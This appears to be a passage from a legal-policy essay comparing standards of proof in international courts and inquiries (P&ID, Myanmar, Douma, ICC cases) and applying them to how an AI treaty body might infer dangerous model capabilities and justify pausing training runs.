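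In *Nigeria v. P&ID* (2023), Mr Justice Robin Knowles of the English High Court found that P&ID had obtained its arbitration award against Nigeria by fraud. It had bribed a senior lawyer at Nigeria's petroleum ministry around the time of the contract, and kept paying her during the arbitration to conceal the earlier bribes. It had also given the arbitrators evidence it knew to be false and held on to confidential legal documents leaked from Nigeria's side.

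A more lenient standard of proof would not have helped the arbitrators, because Nigeria had not alleged bribery before them. Much of the important evidence came later, when Nigeria obtained bank records through foreign courts. An AI treaty body would likewise need records from third parties, such as cloud providers and chip suppliers, because otherwise it could see only what the developer chose to show it.

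### Conditions for an adverse inference

An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld evidence it controls. Many arbitral tribunals follow the International Bar Association's Rules on the Taking of Evidence. Under Article 9 of the 2020 version, a tribunal "may infer" that a document would harm a party's case if the party fails to produce it and gives no satisfactory explanation. This applies when the tribunal ordered the party to produce the document, or when another party requested it and nobody objected in time. Arbitrators decide whether to draw the inference, and the rule gives no guidance on how to decide.

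Jeremy Sharpe, an international arbitration lawyer, proposed five conditions in a 2006 article that other lawyers often cite:

- The party seeking the inference must produce all the supporting evidence it has.
- The other party must have access to the missing evidence.
- The inference must be reasonable, consistent with the known facts and logically connected to what the missing evidence probably contains.
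- The party seeking the inference must already have a prima facie case.
- The other party must know, or have reason to know, that it has to produce the evidence.

The fourth condition prevents a claimant from making a baseless accusation, demanding every document the other side owns, and winning when the other side refuses. But it can also protect the party that hides evidence most thoroughly, since the claimant may then have nothing to build a prima facie case from. The *Corfu Channel* rule reduces this problem by letting a claimant build that case from indirect evidence. It would not help a claimant with no evidence at all, and it probably shouldn't.

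*Metal-Tech* fits these conditions well. The payments were already in evidence, the company should have had records of its own consultants' work, and the panel had asked for an explanation. The inference was also closely connected to what was missing, since a lack of work records suggests that nobody did any work. The missing records would have been poor evidence of, say, tax evasion.

### When a developer refuses access

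Suppose a treaty body asks to test a new AI model and the developer refuses. How much the refusal proves depends on how often developers with harmless models would also refuse. Suppose the body puts the probability of a dangerous capability at 5 per cent before it asks, and that developers who know their model is dangerous would refuse half the time. These figures and those in the second column are invented.

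| Reason a developer with a harmless model might refuse | How often it would refuse | Probability of danger after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Few reasons, because inspectors protect trade secrets | 5% | 34% |
| Fear of leaks to competitors | 25% | 10% |
| It refuses all outside tests on principle | 50% | 5% |

If the threshold for a pause is about 9 per cent, as in the earlier examples, a refusal in the first row would clearly justify pausing. In the second row, the probability is so close to the threshold that a small mistake in the assumptions would change the answer. In the third, the refusal proves nothing. The treaty's drafters can influence which row applies. If inspectors work on the developer's premises, cannot copy the model and face penalties for leaks, a developer with a harmless model has little reason to keep them out.

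The figures also depend on the developer knowing what its model can do. If it has never run the relevant tests, it may be refusing because it is worried or because it wants to avoid finding out, but either is weaker evidence than a concealed result. Albania's silence was informative because its lookouts had almost certainly seen the minelayers.

A developer's refusal to hand over training logs is stronger evidence for some conclusions than for others. The logs record how much computation a run used, how long it lasted and often how the model scored along the way. If electricity use and chip purchases already suggest that a run was larger than the developer declared, the refusal makes an undeclared larger run more likely. The refusal is much weaker evidence that the model can design a weapon, because the developer may be hiding a breach of the computing limit, the use of pirated books or a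 valuable training method. If the logs would have contained the results of biology tests, and a former employee says those results alarmed the company, it is much fairer to draw an inference about biological capability.

The refusal may also come from a government. If a state stops inspectors at the border, a developer that was willing to admit them has withheld nothing, and Sharpe's second condition would protect it from an adverse inference. The state's refusal would still be some evidence, especially if the state knows what the developer is doing. But states keep foreign inspectors out of laboratories for many reasons, including military work unrelated to the model. The treaty body should therefore look for a second, independent source of evidence, as the Court did in Albania's case. Possible sources include former employees, power consumption and the abilities of the developer's earlier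 models.

The conjunction problem also returns if the body builds one inference on another, because each step may be probable while the whole chain is not. For example, the body might infer from missing logs that a run was too large, from the run's size that the model is dangerous, and from that danger, that the developer meant to deceive.

A treaty could avoid many of these inferences by attaching a consequence to the refusal of an inspection. In Britain, a driver who refuses a breath test without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and the police need not prove that the driver was drunk. A treaty could similarly pause a training run whenever the developer refuses a required inspection, until the developer allows it and the inspectors finish their work. The treaty body could then stop the run without deciding what the model could do. This would work only for runs that the body knows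 about. It would still have to infer the existence of secret runs from indirect evidence.

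## "Reasonable grounds to believe" in UN and chemical weapons inquiries

In cases about atrocities and chemical attacks, much of the evidence that courts judge comes from inquiries that cannot compel witnesses to speak or governments to open prisons. These inquiries usually report a fact once they have reasonable grounds to believe it, meaning that reliable, corroborated information would lead a prudent person to believe it. This standard is well below the ICJ's, but in 2026 the Court relied on facts that a UN inquiry had found using it.

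### Why inquiries accept less proof

In *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), the UN human rights office explains that inquiries do not require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they do not establish guilt as courts do. It reports that most use "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe", and a few use the balance of probabilities. *The Accountability Turn in Third Wave Human Rights Fact-Finding* likewise ties an inquiry's standard and methods to its mandate and to how people will use its information.

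The consequences of error support this practice. A wrongful conviction puts an innocent person in prison, whereas a mistaken report usually leads to more investigation, which may expose the mistake. But the killing may continue if an inquiry stays silent because it lacks proof.

The UN office also says that the standard may depend on what information an inquiry can get. This is a worse reason for varying it, because poor access makes an inquiry less sure of its conclusions but doesn't make a wrong conclusion any less harmful. The accused government could also fairly complain that the inquiry had lowered its standard because its case was weak. The ICJ handled the same difficulty better in Myanmar's case by keeping its standard and drawing inferences more freely.

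### From suspicion to belief

The UN commission on Darfur, which reported in January 2005, identified people as suspects when it had reliable material, consistent with other verified circumstances, tending to show that they "may reasonably be suspected" of involvement in a crime. It applied this cautious wording with care, giving the names of 51 suspects to the UN Secretary-General in a sealed file instead of publishing them. Despite the low standard of proof, it concluded that the Sudanese government had not pursued a policy of genocide, which would have been the gravest finding available.

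Later inquiries used similar wording for events as well as people. The Syria commission, which began work in 2011, described an incident if there were reasonable grounds to believe it had occurred. The North Korea commission of 2013 added that "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person" would have reason to believe that the incident had occurred. The Myanmar mission used almost the same test in 2018. Believing something normally takes more evidence than suspecting it, although the difference may be small. The UN standard has no official number, but the American judges surveyed earlier put probable cause, perhaps its closest American equivalent, only about eight points above reasonable suspicion.

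Some inquiries have described their standard confusingly. In 2010 a mission investigated Israel's attack on a flotilla carrying aid to Gaza. The UN office classes the mission's standard as the balance of probabilities, but the members wrote that they wanted to feel "sure of their conclusions". English judges use the word "sure" to explain the criminal standard to juries. A reader cannot tell whether the mission required a probability a little over 50 per cent or one nearer 90. The UN office now advises every inquiry to name and explain its standard.

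The choice also matters outside the UN. Geneva Academy's *Standards of Proof in Fact Finding* describes a research project by Amélie Larocque, Jonathan Somer and Stephen Wilkinson that led to a 2014 report. They compared UN missions with regional bodies, non-governmental organisations and others that make some legal judgements about alleged violations, though most cannot punish anyone.

### How investigators check a story

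Suppose a refugee says that soldiers destroyed the mosque in her village. Under the UN guidance, the investigator interviews her in private and first lets her tell the story in her own words. He then asks how she knows each part, to separate what she saw from what she heard from others. He may ask the same question in several ways. If her answers are inconsistent, he should not assume she is lying, because trauma can also cause inconsistencies.

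He then looks for corroboration, ideally from two other independent and reliable sources. One may be enough if the refugee is reliable and saw the events herself. His own observations can count, such as scars that match a witness's account of torture. The United Nations guidance includes satellite pictures of a mosque that was standing on 8 March 2011 and in ruins on 14 March. They would confirm the destruction and narrow the date to within six days, but they would not show who was responsible.

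Corroboration carries little weight unless the sources are independent. If ten refugees all heard about an event from the same neighbour, they count as one source. Investigators also need to check documents, because someone may have planted them to mislead the investigation. The UN office suggests asking a local person who knows what official papers look like and might notice a missing stamp.

There is often no second witness to sexual violence or torture. Investigators can then check the account against similar incidents and what is known about the place, the alleged perpetrators and their methods. This is reasonable, but a false account based on a widely known pattern would also match. Small details that the witness is unlikely to have learned from other people's accounts are therefore especially valuable.

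When a government refuses to co-operate, inquiries interview witnesses in neighbouring countries and rely more on public statements and other open material. The UN office notes that refusals have not prevented inquiries from reaching conclusions. But a refusal can still distort the evidence, because people who flee abroad may come mostly from one side of a conflict. The office advises investigators to seek testimony from every part of the population.

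### Applying the standard to genocide

The Myanmar mission interviewed 875 victims and witnesses without entering the country. According to UN News (2026), it based its 2018 findings on the "reasonable grounds" standard. It was more careful about genocide, concluding that there was enough information to investigate and prosecute senior generals so that a court could decide the question.

In September 2025, the UN commission of inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel concluded on reasonable grounds that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, through four of the five kinds of act listed in the Genocide Convention. It treated statements by Israeli leaders as direct evidence of intent. It also found that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the evidence as a whole, which is the ICJ's test. Israel, which had refused to co-operate with the commission, rejected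 the report as distorted and false.

The commission thus combined a lenient standard for establishing facts with a strict test for inferring genocidal intent from them. The two are compatible, but the strict test cannot make up for uncertainty about the facts. Suppose an inquiry is 60 per cent sure that events happened as it describes, and 95 per cent sure that, if they did, the perpetrators intended genocide. If its case for intent depends entirely on those events, it can be only 57 per cent sure of genocide. To reach 90 per cent with the same inference, it would have to be about 95 per cent sure of the events.

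These figures may be unfair to the Gaza commission, since some of its evidence was much stronger than its standard required. Many of the leaders' statements were public, and satellite images showed the extent of the destruction. The dispute over these facts is mostly about what they imply. But a reader told only that the commission had "reasonable grounds" cannot tell which facts were nearly certain and which barely met the standard.

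### Graded evidence about chemical attacks

The Joint Investigative Mechanism was a body of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban. The UN Security Council created it in 2015 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Its three-member panel graded evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. Even the lowest grade required evidence credible and reliable enough to support a finding.

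In August 2016 the panel reported on nine attacks. It had sufficient information to attribute two to the Syrian government and one to Islamic State. It considered three more close enough to deserve further work, and in October it attributed one of these, at Qmenas, to the government. The other two remained unattributed. By identifying the three close cases, the panel showed governments where more evidence might settle the matter, which a verdict of "not established" would not have done.

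The panel held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, partly because impurities in the samples matched chemicals from Syria's stockpile. It also disclosed that some hospital records gave admission times before the attack. It could not determine whether the cause was bad record-keeping or a staged incident, but did not think these records undermined its conclusion. Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate in November 2017.

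### Douma, from samples to a perpetrator

The OPCW then created its own Investigation and Identification Team, which uses the standard of reasonable grounds. Its best-known case concerns Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were about to retake from rebels. On the evening of 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an apartment building there.

A separate OPCW fact-finding mission, which could determine whether a chemical weapon had been used but not who had used it, reached the site two weeks later. Its laboratories found no nerve agent. Chlorine gas is hard to detect afterwards because it disperses quickly and chloride salts are common in the environment. But the laboratories found chlorinated organic compounds, which can form when reactive chlorine meets materials such as wood. In March 2019 the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic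 chemical had been used as a weapon, and that it was probably chlorine gas.

The identification team still had to work out who was responsible. It had 70 environmental and medical samples and 66 witness statements, but the Syrian government would not let it into the country. One yellow gas cylinder had ended up in a hole in a roof terrace and another on a bed beneath a broken roof. Specialists simulated the cylinders' fall and compared the results with the damage. They also modelled how gas would have spread through the building where people died. The damage suggested that the cylinders had come from the air, and the rebels had no helicopters. The team also considered Syria and Russia's claim that the rebels had staged the scene, but found no good evidence for it.

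In January 2023 the team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so the chemical evidence could not identify the attacker. The attribution depended on the cylinders having fallen from the air.

In 2019 someone leaked an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who thought it more probable that people had placed the cylinders by hand. If he was right, the case against Syria would fail even though there had been chlorine in the building. The OPCW's director-general replied that the evidence did not support Henderson's view, and the team's later simulations also contradicted it. But the fact-finding mission's published report had not mentioned the disagreement, so critics could present the leak as suppressed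 evidence. Publishing the dissent with a detailed answer would probably have done the OPCW less harm.

Findings on reasonable grounds can have consequences, even when a separate body decides what to do about them. In April 2021, after the team's first report attributed three earlier attacks to Syria, OPCW members voted on the basis of that evidence to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

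### What the ICJ did with the Myanmar mission's work

Myanmar argued that because the UN mission had used a lower standard, the ICJ could place "no reliance" on its findings. Adnan answers that the Court is bound only by its own standard. He is correct, because the evidence behind a finding can be stronger than the mission's standard required. Suppose a school nurse sends home every child with a temperature of 38 degrees or more. A doctor who knows only that she sent a boy home can conclude that his temperature was at least 38. If her notes record 40, the doctor can rely on that reading, even if he would not have sent a child home at 38.

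The judges looked at the notes and, according to Aceris Law, treated the mission's factual reports as generally reliable despite the lower standard, mainly because of its methods and corroboration. They considered the reports together with other evidence and gave no weight to third parties' legal conclusions. The mission could therefore help prove that soldiers had burned villages, but its opinion on whether this amounted to genocide did not count. If the Court takes the same approach in South Africa's pending case against Israel, the Gaza commission's factual findings may matter a great deal, but its conclusion that Israel committed genocide will not.

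The judges also used material from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence for courts. IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* reports that the judges gave considerable weight to IIMM's witness statements and six of its analytical reports because its methods were demanding. Before sharing 40 witness statements with both sides, IIMM obtained consent from those who had provided the information, checked that nobody would be at risk, and removed identifying details where necessary. Both sides relied extensively on IIMM's material, according to its summary of the hearings (IIMM, 2026).

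### Bias, untested witnesses and headlines

Governments accused by an inquiry often call it biased. Myanmar's representative told the ICJ that the mission's reports were "neither reliable nor objective" and amounted to a condemnation without trial (Global Issues, *Myanmar begins defence in landmark genocide case at UN World Court*, 2026). States that had intervened in the case replied that UN reports can be especially credible because they come from a "disinterested witness".

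Neither side is entirely right. The governments on the UN Human Rights Council have their own interests and choose which countries to investigate, but an inquiry can be accurate about one country even if the Council ignored a worse one. Myanmar's lawyers made the better argument that a report's UN status proves nothing by itself, and that judges should look at its sources, methods, quality and access to evidence. The Court took a similar approach, and the mission's factual work still met its standard.

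Another objection is that nobody cross-examines an inquiry's witnesses, many of whom are anonymous. According to Courthouse News, Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, also warned that judges cannot assume a non-governmental organisation's report supports the fact it is cited for. This is good advice, particularly when several reports depend on the same interview.

Publishing witnesses' names could get them killed, however, and witnesses whose names are known may be less truthful if the government can reach them. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them into giving false accounts of the attack. The ICJ reduced the problem in Myanmar's case by hearing three witnesses and an expert called by The Gambia, and one witness called by Myanmar. Cross-examining a few people gives judges some idea of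 how reliable the investigators' methods are, though it cannot verify hundreds of interviews.

People also tend to drop the qualifier when they report a finding. The UN human rights office headed its own press release on the Gaza report with the plain statement that Israel had committed genocide. The report itself explains the standard, and any headline must leave something out, but a reader who sees "the UN finds" may think a court has ruled. The Joint Investigative Mechanism's grades would help, since "sufficient evidence" is short enough for a headline and more informative than "finds".

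### A technical inquiry into an AI model

A technical inquiry could plausibly produce the first AI trigger finding. Governments could appoint one before they had agreed on a permanent body, as they have done after atrocities. Its finding would not bind anyone, but a later treaty body could rely on the facts in it. The OPCW's division of work would suit such an inquiry, with one team establishing what the model can do and a separate team investigating whether the developer had broken any rules.

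The inquiry's task would be easier than the OPCW's in one respect, because a second team can run the same tests on the same model if someone keeps an unaltered copy, whereas nobody can repeat the attack on Douma. The inquiry could also report a dangerous capability without the developer's co-operation if the public version of the model displays it. Testing the public version could hardly establish that a capability is absent, however, because safeguards may hide what the model can do.

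The ICJ accepted the Myanmar mission's facts because it could examine how the mission had found them. An AI inquiry that wants the same treatment should record:

- exactly which model it tested, with a digital fingerprint of the model's files, the tools connected to it and any safeguards that were switched on
- every test it planned and every attempt it made, including failures and abandoned tests
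- the full questions and answers, and marking rules that it fixed before testing began
- which results come from its own tests and which from the developer, former employees or other reports
- any access that the developer or its government refused, and the reasons they gave
- how strong it considers the evidence for each finding, and any dissent within the team

The record of failed attempts is particularly important. If evaluators report that a model gave a novice a working laboratory protocol, a later body needs to know whether this happened in nine attempts out of ten or once in a thousand. It should also know whether the evaluators tried fifty kinds of test and reported only the most alarming result.

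The inquiry should keep its measurements separate from its opinion about the treaty. It might report that six of twenty novices completed a harmless substitute task with the model's help, compared with one of twenty without it. As the ICJ did with genocide, the treaty body should decide for itself whether this gives a malicious person a "substantial chance" of making a weapon.

Some evidence, such as the model's instructions for making a pathogen, would be too dangerous to publish. The IIMM's practice of giving both sides a limited, redacted selection of evidence is a useful precedent. The inquiry could let experts chosen by the developer's government and by its rivals inspect the full material on secure premises. This would also address a weakness in the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under which other governments might never see the evidence for pausing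 a lawful run.

Grading each finding would also help the later body, whose threshold may differ from the inquiry's. If that body's threshold is 9 per cent, as in the earlier examples, an inquiry that reports only what it has reasonable grounds to believe will leave out many dangers that justify a pause. The inquiry should therefore also report capabilities it considers possible but unproven, and estimate how likely each one is.

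Delay may be harder to solve. The Myanmar mission reported in 2018, but the ICJ did not rule on genocide until 2026, and a developer could train many new models in that time. The Court did use the mission's reports earlier, in January 2020, when it ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya while the case continued. A technical inquiry's report could similarly justify a temporary pause while a treaty body examined the evidence.

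## Rising thresholds at the International Criminal Court

An inquiry's report based on "reasonable grounds" may be enough to open a criminal case, but not to send someone to prison. The International Criminal Court (ICC) raises the standard of proof in stages within a single procedure. Its prosecutor needs stronger evidence to arrest a suspect than to start an investigation, stronger evidence still to take the suspect to trial, and the strongest to secure a conviction. The Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, sets these thresholds (consolidated text in International Criminal Court, 2021).

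### The four steps

| Step | What the evidence must show | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation (Articles 15 and 53) | A reasonable basis to believe that someone has committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction | The prosecutor, who also needs the approval of pre-trial judges when acting on his own initiative | Investigators collect evidence, question people and ask states for help |
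| Arrest (Article 58) | Reasonable grounds to believe that a particular person committed such a crime | Pre-trial judges | A warrant, which member states must carry out, and detention in The Hague |
| Trial (Article 61) | Substantial grounds to believe that the person committed each crime charged | Pre-trial judges, after a hearing | The case goes to trial |
| Conviction (Article 66) | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Trial judges | Normally prison |

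The "reasonable basis" for opening an investigation sounds much like the "reasonable grounds" for a warrant, and the two differ mainly in what they apply to. The prosecutor can open an investigation only with evidence that somebody committed a crime, while a warrant requires evidence against a named person. Later steps therefore require more detail as well as more certainty.

To order an arrest, the judges need sufficient evidence and must also think the arrest necessary to make the suspect appear at trial, to stop him obstructing the case or to prevent further crimes. If a summons would be enough, they can issue one on the same evidence.

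At the hearing before trial, the prosecutor may rely on documents and summaries instead of calling witnesses, and the suspect may challenge the evidence and present his own. The judges can confirm a charge, decline to confirm it, or adjourn and ask the prosecutor to consider gathering more evidence. If they decline, the warrant lapses for that charge. The prosecutor may bring the charge again with additional evidence, but after an acquittal he cannot try the person again for the same conduct. The War Crimes Research Office's *The Confirmation of Charges Process at the International Criminal Court* describes the hearing as unique among international criminal bodies.

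### A trial standard at the arrest stage

In July 2008 the prosecutor applied for a warrant against Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, over atrocities against the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples of Darfur. In March 2009 the pre-trial judges issued one for war crimes and crimes against humanity, but a majority refused to include genocide. The prosecutor had relied entirely on inference to show that the Sudanese government intended to destroy these groups.

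The majority first held that the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence had to be that there were reasonable grounds to believe genocidal intent existed. This formula is defensible, and means little more than that the judges must be satisfied that such grounds exist. But in the next paragraph the majority dropped the reasonable grounds from the formula, and said it had to reject the application if genocidal intent was "only one of several reasonable conclusions". It then found other reasonable explanations for the crimes. For example, it thought that official statements pointed to persecution rather than destruction, and that a government might conceal crimes that fell short of genocide.

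If the evidence suggests a 45 per cent probability that the government meant to destroy the groups and a 55 per cent probability that it meant only to persecute them, both conclusions are reasonable, so the application fails the majority's test. Yet 45 per cent is higher than the 42 per cent that American judges, on average, gave for reasonable suspicion in the survey described earlier. Judge Anita Ušacka dissented, arguing that the majority was in effect demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that an inference of genocide needed only to be reasonable.

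The appeal judges agreed with her criticism. In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010), they reasoned that a prosecutor who must show that genocidal intent is the only reasonable conclusion must rule out every other one, which amounts to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Statute requires that standard only at trial, after the prosecutor has had a chance to gather more evidence. The appeal judges unanimously reversed the refusal but left the new decision to the pre-trial judges. In July 2010, those judges found reasonable grounds to believe that al-Bashir was responsible for genocide, according to a later court document (International Criminal Court, 2010).

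This reasoning also bears on the ICJ, which uses the same test to decide whether a state committed genocide. If the ICC's appeal judges are right, the ICJ's "only reasonable inference" test amounts to proof beyond reasonable doubt. That supports Milanovic's view that the ICJ's standard is indistinguishable from the criminal one in practice, although the ICC's rulings do not bind the ICJ.

The pre-trial judges had named the correct standard and then applied a stricter one, so a treaty will not prevent this mistake just by stating the standard clearly. The mistake would be easy to repeat with AI, since an alarming test score nearly always has a possible harmless explanation. Drafters could provide that such an explanation does not block the early steps. Correcting the mistake in al-Bashir's case took sixteen months, which mattered little because no state had arrested him, but a training run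 might be over in a fraction of that time.

### Cases that failed at a later step

Callixte Mbarushimana was a leader of the FDLR, a Rwandan militia in eastern Congo, and lived in Paris. ICC judges found reasonable grounds for his arrest, and French police detained him in October 2010. In December 2011 a majority of the pre-trial judges declined to confirm any of the charges. They found substantial grounds to believe that the militia had committed war crimes, but not that Mbarushimana had contributed to them. He went free within days.

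The prosecutor appealed, arguing that the pre-trial judges should have left contradictions in the evidence for the trial judges to resolve. The appeal judges disagreed. They seem to have had little choice, because a judge who must overlook contradictions cannot tell whether the grounds are substantial. The disadvantage is that the pre-trial hearing can grow into a trial itself.

The case against Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, got further. Prosecutors accused him of crimes against humanity in the violence that followed his refusal to give up power after the 2010 election. In June 2013 the pre-trial judges thought the evidence too weak but adjourned to let the prosecutor look for more. A year later a majority confirmed the charges. The trial opened in January 2016, and in January 2019 a majority of the trial judges acquitted him after the prosecution's evidence, without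 hearing a defence case.

The acquittal does not prove the pre-trial judges were wrong to confirm the charges, since evidence can provide substantial grounds and still leave reasonable doubt. If every confirmed case ended in conviction, they would probably be requiring too much evidence. But Gbagbo spent more than seven years in custody, from November 2011, on evidence that never met the standard for conviction.

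The available totals are rough. The University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court* counts over 60 arrest warrants and 9 summonses, with 13 convictions and 4 acquittals as of 2026. Seven of the convictions were for international crimes, and the rest were for witness tampering. The figure of seven is slightly out of date because it does not cover the Central African Republic. The ICC convicted two men from that country, Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Édouard Ngaïssona, in July 2025, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action. With or without these two convictions, the judges acquitted about a third of those who received a final verdict on international crimes.

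Few cases have failed at the hearing before trial. JusticeInfo's *Welcome to the ICC “Facts and figures”*, an older count, lists 37 suspects of international crimes, and Mbarushimana was one of only four whose charges the judges had declined to confirm. The largest group of unfinished cases involves the 32 defendants who were still at large in early 2026, and their absence is not a sign of weak evidence. The gap between 60 warrants and a handful of convictions therefore does not measure how much stricter the last standard is than the earlier ones.

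### Duterte and Kony

The case against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, is a recent example of what counts as substantial grounds. Prosecutors accuse him of crimes against humanity in his "war on drugs", in which they say thousands died. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) reports that they based the charges on 49 incidents with 78 victims. They relied partly on speeches in which he vowed to kill drug dealers. According to CNA's *Former Philippine President Duterte to face ICC trial after judges confirm charges*, his lawyer argued that there was "no smoking gun", because no witness to any of the incidents would say that Duterte had directly ordered him to kill someone.

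On 23 April 2026 the pre-trial judges unanimously confirmed all the charges. They explained that they were not applying the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that confirming the charges was not a finding of guilt (Geducos, 2026, *ICC*). The missing order may matter more at trial, where the judges will have to rule out any reasonable possibility that the killers acted without his direction. Indirect evidence can still satisfy even the strictest standard, as it did in Myanmar's case.

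Joseph Kony, who led a Ugandan rebel group called the Lord's Resistance Army, has been wanted by the ICC since 2005 and remains at large. In November 2025 pre-trial judges confirmed 39 charges against him in his absence, the first time the ICC had done so. Article 61 of the Rome Statute permits this if a suspect has fled or cannot be found. The court cannot try him until he appears, because the Statute requires the accused to be present at trial.

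The two cases show that stronger proof does not always lead to a more severe consequence. Duterte was detained when the judges had found only reasonable grounds against him, while Kony remained free even after they had found substantial grounds.

### Separate thresholds in the Genocide Convention

The ICJ's 2026 judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* also uses several thresholds, but attaches them to different duties. As Akin explain:

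- A state must act to prevent genocide once it is aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious risk that someone will commit it.
- A state must investigate once there are reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has committed genocide or a related offence, such as conspiracy or incitement.
- The Court will find that a state committed genocide only if the evidence is fully conclusive.

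At the ICC, a case must pass each stage to reach the next. The duties under the Genocide Convention do not depend on one another, so a state can break one without breaking the others, as Serbia did when it failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. A government that sees a serious risk of genocide must act before the killing is over and the evidence is complete. How much it must do depends on its ability to influence the people involved.

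The threshold that triggers a duty differs from the standard for proving that a state neglected it. Suppose a school tells its teachers to call a doctor whenever a child may have swallowed a battery. A teacher finds a toddler beside an open toy with its battery missing, and does nothing. She has broken the rule even if the battery later turns up under a chair. Before disciplining her, the head teacher should be sure that she saw the open toy, but need not show that the child swallowed anything.

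The ICJ works similarly. Aceris Law notes that finding a failure to prevent or punish genocide requires a high level of certainty, while the duty to investigate arises at a lower threshold. The judges therefore had to be highly certain that there had been reasonable grounds for suspicion and that Myanmar's response had been inadequate. They found its commissions, military proceedings and few prosecutions insufficient. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the judges ordered Myanmar to end its failure to investigate, prosecute and punish.

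An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. A developer would have to test a model once there were reasonable grounds to suspect a dangerous capability. If the developer failed to do so, the treaty body could find a breach by proving that those grounds existed, without proving that the model was dangerous.

The duty to prevent genocide is a worse model in one respect. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the ICJ held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Under that rule, the teacher would not be responsible once someone found the battery. Likewise, a developer who ignored a serious risk would not be responsible until the catastrophe happened, when a finding of breach would be of little use.

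### Stronger proof for heavier restrictions

The formula from decision theory supports applying the ICC's approach to AI, with more evidence required for a long halt than for an extra test, only under certain conditions. A body considering a heavier restriction should compare the extra burden it would impose if the model is harmless with the extra harm it would prevent, net of any added burden, if the model is dangerous. The table below uses invented figures and compares each row with the one above it.

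| Restriction | Extra cost if harmless | Extra net benefit if dangerous | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors run more tests | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| The developer pauses the run | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| All developers halt similar runs | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The thresholds rise because each further restriction imposes a greater burden for the harm it prevents. If this is not so, the case for a gradual approach fails. Suppose monitoring a run imposes a burden of 5 units and prevents only 10 units of harm, because watching a model does not stop anyone stealing it, while adding a pause imposes another 5 and prevents another 90. Together they impose a burden of 10 and prevent 100 units of harm, so the body should do nothing when the probability of harm is below 10 per cent and order both when it is above. Monitoring alone is never the best choice, and a treaty that made the body try it first would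 waste time when the danger was greatest.

The figures in the table also suggest that an AI treaty should not borrow the ICC's standards of proof along with its steps. Even the heaviest restriction in the table needs only 50 per cent, far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ICC's practice of reassessing the evidence under a stricter test before imposing a heavier restriction is still worth borrowing. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring that "indicates" a worrisome capability can justify a pause of one day or of ten years. The draft could instead allow a short pause on that basis and require a firmer finding to extend it.

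In Duterte's case, later evidence still concerns the same alleged past crimes, but an AI model may change between one step and the next. If training continues while inspectors gather evidence, they may prove only what the model could do two months earlier. Pausing training solves this but also prevents anyone from seeing what the finished model would have been able to do.

### When an early step brings most of the cost

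The main objection to a gradual approach is that even the early steps may be burdensome. Duterte had spent more than 20 months in custody by 30 November 2026, the date set for the opening of his trial, according to the timeline in the International Criminal Court's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026). For a man of 81, that may be a large part of any sentence he could serve. Gbagbo spent seven years in custody, a heavy penalty for someone the judges then acquitted.

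A short pause could be similarly damaging for an AI developer. A developer three months ahead of its rivals may lose its whole lead in a three-month pause, and announcing that its model might be dangerous could drive away customers even if the tests later clear it. In the table, the threshold for pausing a run would rise from 9 to 50 per cent if the pause cost 55 instead of 10, because its net benefit would also fall, from 100 to 55. The threshold should therefore depend on the pause's actual cost, even when the pause is temporary. But the objection does not justify requiring near-certainty, since a dangerous model may also do most of its damage early.

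Repeated decisions also take time. In their study of why ICC proceedings last so long, Gumpert and Nuzban point out that judges scrutinise a case when they issue the warrant and again when they confirm the charges. The ICC prosecutor opened the Philippine investigation in September 2021, more than five years before the date set for trial. At that pace, a treaty body would still be on its second step when the AI model became obsolete, so each step would need a deadline.

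The Rome Statute contains some protection against burdensome early measures, and most of it would work for AI. The most useful part is the requirement that an arrest be necessary. Similarly, anyone who wants to pause a training run should have to show that a milder measure would not be enough. If a model is dangerous only when the public can use it, the body deciding on the pause can forbid its release and let training continue, much as the ICC can issue a summons instead of an arrest warrant. A ban on release is not enough if the model might be stolen or cause harm during training.

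Under Article 60, ICC judges must review a suspect's detention periodically, and must consider releasing him if the prosecutor causes an inexcusable delay. An AI pause could likewise end on a fixed date unless the body met the stricter test for extending it. This would press the body to finish its work but also reward a developer for stalling, so days on which the developer withheld access should not count toward the deadline.

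Article 85 of the Statute gives people a right to compensation for unlawful arrest, but a person who was lawfully detained and then acquitted can receive it only in exceptional circumstances, after a grave and manifest miscarriage of justice. In 2022 the Court rejected a compensation claim from Charles Blé Goudé, whom it had acquitted together with Gbagbo. An AI treaty could have the states that benefit from caution compensate developers for pauses that turn out to be unnecessary, provided that the developers had fully disclosed their test results. Developers would then have less reason to hide an ambiguous result.

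## Interim orders made before the facts are proved

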